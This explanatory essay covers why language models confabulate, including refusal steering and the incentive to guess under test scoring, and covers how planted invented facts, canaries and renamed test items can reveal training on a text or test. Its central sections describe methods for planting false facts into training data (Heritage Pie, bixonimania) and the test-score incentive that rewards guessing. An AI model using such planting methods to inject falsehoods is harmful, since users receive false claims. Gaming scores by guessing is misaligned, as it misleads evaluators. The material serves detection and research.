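When steering stopped the model from refusing, it mostly gave wrong answers, so it had not been refusing questions it could otherwise have answered correctly. When the model had answered wrongly, steering it towards refusal nearly always changed the opening to something like "As of my knowledge cutoff", but it usually still gave an answer. Forcing it to start with those words, without changing its internal activity, had about the same effect.

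Kazei searched for a feature that marks confabulation, found none, and concluded that a confabulation in this model is just an ordinary attempt to answer without the necessary fact. The autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the model's activity, so it could have missed such a feature. The study also doesn't directly test name recognition, because nearly every question about a recent event mentioned a year, and the year may have triggered the refusals.

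Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it didn't answer correctly, which fits the account of Claude much better. Kazei suggests that the default depends on how developers train a model after pretraining. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) also found that some models often responded that they didn't know a person, while others always wrote a confident biography.

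How often models make up an answer also depends on the type of question. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four models on 15 kinds of fact about invented things, such as which constellation contains the invented star "Bolo-03459". For some kinds of fact, a single formula roughly converts a model's representation of any subject into its representation of the answer. The better such a formula fitted, the more often the models made up an answer (correlations of 0.58 to 0.84). Such a formula gives a result even for an invented subject. Familiarity with the name can't explain this pattern, or why models in *PhantomBench* described invented terms more often than they gave dates for them.

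Apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in 2024, the models steered in these studies have at most 12 billion parameters. The leading models of late 2026 may work differently.

### Familiarity is not truth

A model may have read a great deal about something that doesn't exist, such as Bikini Bottom, the underwater city in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) separates familiarity from truth by comparing statements from known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", with newly invented ones, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

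The researchers first asked 21 open models whether various real-world statements were true, false or neither. They then asked again with 100 fictional or invented statements at the start of the prompt. They used two sets of invented statements, one that imitated the letter patterns of the real-world statements and one that imitated those of the fictional statements. The retraction rate is the share of true statements that a model accepted the first time but not the second. The table shows the median rate across models for two of the three subjects.

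| Statements added to the prompt | Cities | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| From known fiction | 27% | 34% |
| Invented, with real-world letter patterns | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, with fictional letter patterns | 53% | 67% |

The unfamiliar added statements disrupted the models' judgments more than the familiar ones, though neither kind is true of the real world. Dies and colleagues also estimated familiarity from the probabilities the models gave to the statements' words. By this measure, false statements about real things, such as one that puts the Indonesian city of Palembang in the Dominican Republic, were more familiar on average than statements from fiction. A model that judged truth by familiarity would therefore accept falsehoods about well-known places and doubt true statements about obscure ones.

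The two kinds of statement aren't perfectly comparable, because the example from fiction puts an imaginary city in a real ocean, while the invented example makes up both the city and the country. The invented statements may have caused more trouble partly because they contain less that makes sense. The retractions also seem to reflect how the models responded to the prompt more than a change in how they represent truth. When the researchers trained classifiers on the models' internal activity and changed which statements counted as true, fewer than 8% of the true statements changed classification.

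### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain confabulation by what training and testing reward. Their argument has two parts.

The first part concerns pretraining. A model that never produced false statements could be used to sort true statements from false ones, by checking which ones it gives a high probability. But some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model whose probabilities fit its training data well must therefore make errors on such facts, even if the data contains no errors. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, they expect the model to give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays. A model that always said "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would predict ordinary text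 very poorly.

The second part of the explanation is that later training doesn't remove the problem, because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Nine of the ten popular tests that the researchers examined are scored this way.

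They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for a guess is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3.)

| Chance of being right | Average score, no penalty | Average score, wrong answers cost 3 |
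|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365, a random birthday | 0.003 | −2.99 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

"I don't know" scores zero in both columns. With the penalty, a model that is 60% sure should say "I don't know", even though its answer would be right more often than wrong.

Suppose a test asks for a person's birthday and doesn't penalize wrong answers. If the person is invented, no date is correct, so a model scores zero whether it guesses or abstains. But a model usually can't be certain that an unfamiliar name is invented and not just rare. As long as there is some chance that the person exists and the guess is right, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining.

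### How the two accounts fit together

The work on internal signals describes how a model answers or refuses, and the incentive account describes why it tends to guess after training. In signal detection theory, the model's familiarity with the name would be the evidence, and training would set how strong that familiarity must be for the model to answer.

The Polish models seem to have too low a threshold for answering. Their activity separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, yet they answered nearly every question. Training that penalized wrong answers might fix this, because their activity already contained the information needed to abstain.

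The Karpathy error is harder to fix with a higher threshold, because the evidence itself was misleading. The model would refuse more questions about Karpathy, including some it could answer. It would need a signal for whether it knows the particular fact, and researchers have had less success finding one. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in an older Gemma model that ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 73% of the time, where chance is 50%.

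An experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that the threshold for giving an answer is easy to change. They asked two models trivia questions in many wordings and examined the questions that the models first got wrong. The models gave confident wrong answers in every wording on 36% of these questions. This fell to 4% when one of the instructions also allowed them to say "I don't know", and expressions of uncertainty made up nearly all of the difference. The models could evidently express doubt but hadn't done so without being invited to. These figures leave out questions that the models first answered correctly, so they don't show whether the invitation would also have reduced the number of right answers. Methods for detecting false answers missed half of the confident errors that remained.

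The incentive account does not easily explain models that refuse too much. Llama 3.1 8B refused most of the answerable questions in Bang and colleagues' tests, although a refusal scores no points on most popular tests. Kazei notes that Meta trained the Llama 3 models to refuse questions that they had answered confidently and wrongly. Developers can evidently reward refusals even when popular tests don't, so the scoring of those tests can't by itself explain how a particular model behaves.

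Kalai and colleagues argue mathematically and didn't train models under the two scoring rules. To test their argument, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same questions, penalizing wrong answers in only one copy, and then ask both about invented names and rare real ones. If the penalized copy made up as many answers as the other, the incentive account would be missing an important cause. If it made up fewer without refusing more questions it could answer about rare names, it would have become better at separating questions it can answer from those it can't, which a change of threshold alone can't explain. Researchers could then remove the familiarity direction from that copy. If it still distinguished invented names from real ones equally well, it would have to be using some other signal.

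## Can invented items reveal what a model was trained on?

The developers of the leading commercial models don't publish their training data. Authors who suspect that a model was trained on their books, or researchers who suspect that it was trained on their test questions, have to look for evidence in the model's answers. Invented items can help with this. A tester can replace the real names in an existing test with made-up ones and see whether the score falls. Or a writer can put a made-up fact into a text before publishing it and later check whether a model can reproduce the fact. The second method gives much stronger evidence, but it can't be used on texts that have already been published.

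### Renaming the questions

Test questions and answers that get into a model's training data can inflate its score, a problem researchers call contamination. Developers have some reason to let it happen, because customers compare models by test scores. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) cites evidence that developers sometimes train on test data, whether or not they mean to.

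A model that has memorized the answers should do worse when the names change, since the questions no longer match what it stored. But a drop alone doesn't prove that the questions were in its training data, because renaming can lower a score for other reasons, as it did on Khouja and colleagues' unpublished language problems.

A tester can estimate these other effects with a second test, similar to the first but published after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. The model can't have memorized the newer questions, so any drop on them must have another cause. The results in this table are hypothetical.

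| Model | Test published | Original names | Invented names | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Before the cutoff | 82% | 68% | 14 points |
| A | After the cutoff | 75% | 69% | 6 points |
| B | Before the cutoff | 82% | 68% | 14 points |
| B | After the cutoff | 76% | 63% | 13 points |

The estimated effect of leakage is the drop on the older test minus the drop on the newer one, which is 14 − 6 = 8 points for model A and 14 − 13 = 1 point for model B. The tester needs all four scores to see this difference, because changing the names in the older test lowers both models' scores by the same 14 points. Both models also score 6 or 7 points lower on the newer test with its original names, but that may just mean the newer test is harder.

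Even 8 points is weak evidence if the tests are short. If each test had 500 questions and the four scores varied independently, the estimate would have a standard error of about 4 points. The actual standard error is probably smaller, because a model tends to get both versions of a question right or both wrong.

The comparison also works only if the two tests differ in nothing but their dates. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, explain why this is hard to arrange. Newer texts mention newer events and people, and may differ in subject or style. If the newer test is about less famous people, for example, changing their names may lower the model's score less, and the tester would mistake the difference for leakage. The cutoff is also uncertain, because developers may update a model without announcing a new date,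 and OpenAI has acknowledged that its training data can include material from after the official cutoff.

Renaming can also fail to hide a leaked question. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized Blocksworld from its structure after random strings had replaced all the names. A model that recognized a leaked question this way could still use the memorized answer, which would make the estimate of leakage too low.

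### Trap streets and false words

Mapmakers had a similar problem long before language models. Two companies that survey the same town will draw the same streets, so matching maps don't prove that one copied the other. Some publishers therefore add a *trap street*, a street that doesn't exist. Competitors wouldn't find it by surveying the town, so if it appears on their map, they probably copied it.

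Dictionary publishers have done the same with words. The *New Oxford American Dictionary* of 2001 included "esquivalience", which one of its editors had made up and defined as the wilful avoidance of one's official responsibilities. The word later appeared on Dictionary.com.

A trap can fail if the invented item becomes real. In the 1930s, the General Drafting Company put an invented hamlet called Agloe on its map of New York State. When Agloe later appeared on a Rand McNally map, it looked like proof of copying. But by then someone who had seen the name on a map had built a shop there and called it the Agloe General Store, so Rand McNally could reply that Agloe was a real place.

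### Canaries and copyright traps

The simplest trap for a language model is a *canary*, a random string that someone plants in a text. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. The publisher can hide the number in page code that browsers don't display but that programs collecting training data may still copy. If a model later gives that number a much higher probability than other nine-digit numbers, the developer probably trained the model on the article.

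A model rarely memorizes a string that appears only once in its training data, so whoever plants the string usually has to repeat it. The *copyright traps* that Meeus and colleagues proposed in 2024 are long sequences of words repeated many times. This makes them easier for a model to learn, but also easier for a developer to find, because developers routinely remove repeated text before training.

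Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, tested three kinds of trap against such filters: ten copies of a random string, 25 copies of an English passage, and 25 different descriptions of an invented dish. A standard filter for long repeated passages removed about half of the copies of the English passage but missed the random strings because they were only ten characters long. They then built a filter like one a developer might use to remove traps, based on how often short sequences of text occur and how predictable they are. This filter could pick out both the random strings and the repeated passage. None of the filters could distinguish the descriptions of the dish from ordinary text.

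That last result depends on how well the filters work. A developer could also filter out named things that appear on only one website, which would remove many invented dishes but also many real, obscure things.

### The pheasant and okra pie

Cui and colleagues made their planted facts in four steps:

1. They picked a type of thing, such as food, and had a language model make up a name for it: "Heritage Pie".
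2. For each of four attributes (country, protein, vegetable and fruit), a model listed 50 plausible values.
3. They drew one value from each list at random, which gave Argentina, pheasant, okra and papaya.
4. Another model wrote many different documents about the dish, all of which mention these four values.

The random draw makes the fact hard to guess. An American pie with apples would have been easy.

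To test a model, they measured its loss on a sentence that states the planted fact. The loss is the average of −log p over the pieces of the sentence, so a low loss means that the model finds the sentence probable. A low loss proves little by itself, because some sentences are easy to predict anyway. The researchers therefore made 1,000 control facts by drawing other values from the same lists, such as a Heritage Pie from France with turkey. They then calculated

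z = (loss on planted fact − mean control loss) / standard deviation of control losses.

Suppose that the control facts have a mean loss of 3.20 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and that the planted fact has a loss of 2.84. (These numbers are hypothetical.) Then

z = (2.84 − 3.20) / 0.15 = −2.4.

The control losses roughly follow a bell curve, so about 5% of them should have a z below −1.7. Cui and colleagues use that value as their threshold, so a z of −2.4 counts as evidence that the model trained on the documents. A loss of 3.05 would give a z of −1.0, which would not count as evidence.

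A 5% threshold is fairly loose for an accusation, because a publisher who planted 20 unrelated facts and tested each one should expect about one false alarm even if nobody had used the texts. At −2.4, the chance of a false alarm on a single fact is about 0.8%.

The researchers trained small models (160 million parameters) on 100 million subword pieces of web text plus the planted documents. When they planted 256 documents, less than 0.1% of the training data, the result passed the threshold at every document length they tried. Facts with more attributes gave a stronger signal. Hiding the descriptions inside existing documents worked about as well as adding them separately. Repeating one document word for word gave a slightly stronger signal than varying the wording, but the difference shrank with more documents, and repeated documents are easier to filter out.

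### Asking a closed model

Most commercial models don't reveal the probabilities needed to calculate a loss, so Cui and colleagues also tested whether they could simply ask a model about the pie. They took OLMo-7B, an open model already trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, and trained it further on 100 million tokens plus 1,000 documents about Heritage Pie. They then trained it to answer trivia questions. When they asked it about each attribute 100 times, it gave the planted value 76.5% of the time on average.

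The random draw again makes it possible to say how likely a lucky guess is. Suppose a model that has never read about Heritage Pie always guesses Argentina. The researchers drew the country from a list of 50, so the probability that they drew the model's favourite was 1 in 50. For all four attributes, the probability is

(1/50)⁴ = 1 in 6.25 million.

This holds whatever the model's preferences are, as long as the planter made the four draws independently. It also holds if a restaurant somewhere sells a "heritage pie", since that pie is very unlikely to be an Argentine one with pheasant, okra and papaya.

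Cui and colleagues report a z-score of 15.8 for this test, where a high value means more correct answers than chance would give. Asking 100 times gives a more stable measure of what the model tends to answer, but the 100 answers aren't separate pieces of evidence, because the researchers drew the attributes only once. A commercial chatbot may be harder to test than OLMo, because it may decline to answer even when it has learned something about the pie, or it may search the web and find the planted page.

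### Would it work on a leading model?

The figure of 256 documents comes from very small models trained on very little text. When Cui and colleagues increased the training text to a billion tokens, the signal weakened. If the planted documents had to make up the same share of the training data, a corpus of ten trillion tokens would need about 26 million documents about Heritage Pie, more than any ordinary publisher could supply.

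The required share may be much smaller for large models. Cui and colleagues point to earlier work in which models learned rare facts from relatively few mentions, and to Wei and colleagues' random strings, which worked as traps for real large models. In Cui and colleagues' own experiments, models with 410 million and one billion parameters gave a stronger signal than the smallest one when there were few planted documents.

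The test on OLMo-7B came closest to a realistic case. The model's z was −5.4 after the extra training and still −4.6 after it had learned to answer trivia questions, so later training didn't erase the planted fact. However, the model was trained on all 1,000 documents in a short final stage. In ordinary pretraining they would be scattered through trillions of pieces of text, and the model might forget most of what it learned from one document before it reached the next. The experiment shows that a large model can learn the fact, but not how many documents an outsider would have to plant before pretraining. I suspect the method is more practical for the owner of a large website, who can hide a fact on thousands of pages, than for someone with a single book.

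Planted facts also put falsehoods into the training data. Cui and colleagues reply that the text would be invisible to ordinary visitors, so only someone who copied the page without permission would be affected. But the users of that person's model would be affected too, and they might be harmed if the planted fact were about a drug rather than a pie.

Falsehoods suit test questions even less, because the questions have to stay accurate. Huang and colleagues therefore mark a test without inventing anything. They choose 250 random pairs of common words, such as "primarily" and "occurs", and have a language model edit the questions so that the words in each pair appear together more often. To check whether a model was trained on the test, they ask it to write thousands of questions and measure whether the secret pairs occur together more than other pairs do. On three tests and four open models,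 their method found the mark in 58 of 60 runs at a 5% false-positive rate. It needs only the model's written output. So far, they have tested it only on fine-tuning, with models of up to nine billion parameters.

### Why the choice has to be random

A writer who planted no invented items in her article may still want to know whether a model trained on it. Researchers have developed many methods for this, called *membership inference attacks*. Typically, they measure the model's loss on the article and conclude that the model trained on it if the loss is unusually low. Zhang and colleagues argue that such methods can't prove that a commercial model trained on a particular text, because nobody knows their false-positive rate.

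The false-positive rate is the probability that the method would accuse a developer who did not use the article. To measure it directly, one would have to train the same model many times without the article and see how often its loss was just as low. Outsiders don't have the training data or the exact procedure, and training a large model even once costs far too much. Zhang and colleagues examine three substitutes and reject them all:

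| Compare the article with | Problem |
|---|---|
| Articles from after the training cutoff | They mention newer events, so the model may find them less probable for that reason alone |
| Articles from just before and just after the cutoff | The result says nothing about older articles, and the developer may have collected that source much earlier |
| Unpublished drafts of the same article | The final version is usually better written, and other people may have quoted it |

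Their example of the last problem is Harry Potter. Even if J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne, a model trained only on Wikipedia would assign a higher probability to sentences about Harry Potter than to the same sentences about Leo Osborne, because Wikipedia has many pages about Harry Potter. The test would wrongly indicate that the developer had trained the model on the novels. Similarly, a chatbot's ability to summarize a novel, which some authors have used as evidence in a lawsuit against OpenAI, doesn't show that the developer trained on the novel, because the summary could come from reviews.

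A random canary avoids both difficulties. Suppose a publisher draws one string from a list of 1,000, plants it, and keeps the other 999 private. Later, a model ranks all 1,000 by probability. If the developer never used the text, the model's ranking has nothing to do with the draw, so the planted string is equally likely to be in any position. The probability that it lands in the top k is at most

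k / 1,000,

which is 1% for k = 10. The model may have strange preferences among the strings, but this doesn't matter, because the publisher's draw could not have taken them into account. No one has to train a second model.

This works only if the draw is random and the planted string doesn't influence anything else in the training data. A meaningless string hidden in a page's code is likely to meet the second condition, because few people will quote it. Heritage Pie meets the first, since the researchers drew its attributes at random, but is less likely to meet the second, because a food blogger who came across the description might repeat it. A positive result would then show that the model was trained on some text about the pie, but not that it was trained on the page where the description was planted.

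Zhang and colleagues accept one kind of evidence from texts that contain no trap, which is a model's word-for-word reproduction of a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt. Chance can't plausibly explain such a match. However, many models were trained on texts that they can't reproduce, so a failure to extract a passage doesn't show that the developer left the text out of the training data.

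The same reasoning can improve renaming tests. A test's makers could prepare 20 versions with different invented names, publish one at random, and keep the other 19 private, instead of inventing new names after the test has been public for years. If a model had never seen the test, the published version would have at most a 1 in 20 chance of getting the model's single highest score. A higher score on that version than on the others would be evidence of leakage. Real names couldn't explain the difference, because all 20 versions would use invented ones.

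A 2025 method called STAMP takes a similar approach with reworded questions, comparing a model's loss on the published wording with its loss on private rewordings. Huang and colleagues found that it can raise more false alarms than it should on models that never saw the test. They could check this because they knew what those models were trained on, which is rarely known for commercial models.

### An eye disease that never existed

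In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called *bixonimania*. It supposedly turned eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. The team described it in two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers posted online without peer review. Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show students how information gets from the web into a chatbot's answers.

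A careful reader would almost certainly have noticed the joke. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial with "fifty made-up individuals" and thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its funding and "its work in advanced trickery". It also reports that people with skin types Q and Z were worst affected, although the real scale runs from I to VI.

Chatbots repeated the claim anyway in 2024, *Nature* reported in April 2026. According to Smithsonian magazine's summary of that report, *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania in April 2024 as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of the questions described the symptoms without naming the disease.

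Doctors also wrote about bixonimania as if it were real. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) called it "an emerging form" of the condition in one sentence of their discussion and cited a source. The journal, *Cureus*, retracted the paper in March 2026. Osmanovic Thunström believes that this citation in a peer-reviewed journal had made the disease look more credible to chatbots.

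### Training or live search?

News reports often present bixonimania as a case of bad training data. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström also points to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. But she says chatbots can also take information from the internet in real time, and she doesn't describe a test that would tell these two sources apart.

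The dates suggest that the first answers came from live search. The earliest blog post appeared in March 2024, and the chatbots were repeating the claim by April, before the second preprint existed. Developers normally take months to train and release a model. Copilot was also built around Microsoft's search engine.

A later hoax shows how quickly search can spread a false claim. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Thomas Germain describes publishing a page on his website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, Google's AI summaries and ChatGPT were repeating the claim. Nobody retrains a large model that fast, so they must have found the page through search.

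Confabulation is a third possibility, but it doesn't fit the answers well. A model with no information about bixonimania would probably have described a psychiatric disorder, because of the ending "-mania", and would have been unlikely to mention blue light unless the question did. A model prompted only with a description of pink eyelids can't produce the word "bixonimania" by guessing.

A tester could separate training from search with three checks:

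- Ask the same model with web search switched off. If it still describes the disease, it has probably stored the information.
- Ask an older model whose training data ended before March 2024, also without search. It shows what a model says when it can only guess.
- Ask for a detail that appears in a preprint but rarely in news coverage, such as the 15% rise in pigmentation that the second one reports.

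Even then, bixonimania would be weaker evidence of what a model was trained on than Heritage Pie. Its inventors chose the symptoms and cause to sound plausible, so nobody can calculate how often a model that had never seen the term would give the same answers.

### When everyone knows about the trap

Bixonimania can no longer show whether a developer trained on the hoax preprints. The preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* on April 10, 2026, but a model can still learn the details from an encyclopedia article and worldwide press coverage. Several chatbots changed their answers after *Nature* published its report. A model that now calls the disease a hoax may have learned that from such coverage, so its answer doesn't show how it would treat another invented disease.

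Corrections can strengthen a false claim. After Germain revealed his own hoax in a BBC article, another journalist published a page claiming that she had won a later contest. A chatbot still named Germain as the champion. He thinks this was partly because his article repeated the claim while explaining that it was false.

Heritage Pie has the same problem. The paper by Cui and colleagues prints the country and all three ingredients, so a future model may know them from the paper, and anyone who wants to use the method needs to invent a new dish.

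Testers can protect their items in three ways, each with its own weakness.

| Method | What it prevents | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the items private | Other people can't quote or discuss them | Outsiders can't check the test, and a company sees every question that a tester sends to its model |
| Generate new items for each test | Old answers are useless | New items may be easier or harder, and a model may learn the pattern behind them |
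| Publish with an expiry date | Nobody relies on an old item for a newer model | Training cutoffs are uncertain, and someone may leak the items early |

For renaming tests, generating new items is usually best. A tester can publish the program that makes the names, so others can check the method, and still draw a fresh set each time. Expiry dates are useful for items that are already public. A result from before publication remains valid for the model that produced it, but the same items can't show whether a later model has improved.

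A planted fact can't be regenerated in this way, because it has to be in the text before a developer copies the text. A publisher can instead plant many unrelated facts and use only one per investigation. Asking a company's chatbot about Heritage Pie, or describing the pie in court, reveals that fact but leaves the others secret.

Because the draw is secret, the publisher must later convince a judge that it was random and took place before the model was trained. Otherwise the developer could object that the publisher asked the model about many invented dishes and picked the one it happened to describe correctly. The publisher can answer that objection by depositing a sealed, dated copy of the lists and draws with a third party before publication.
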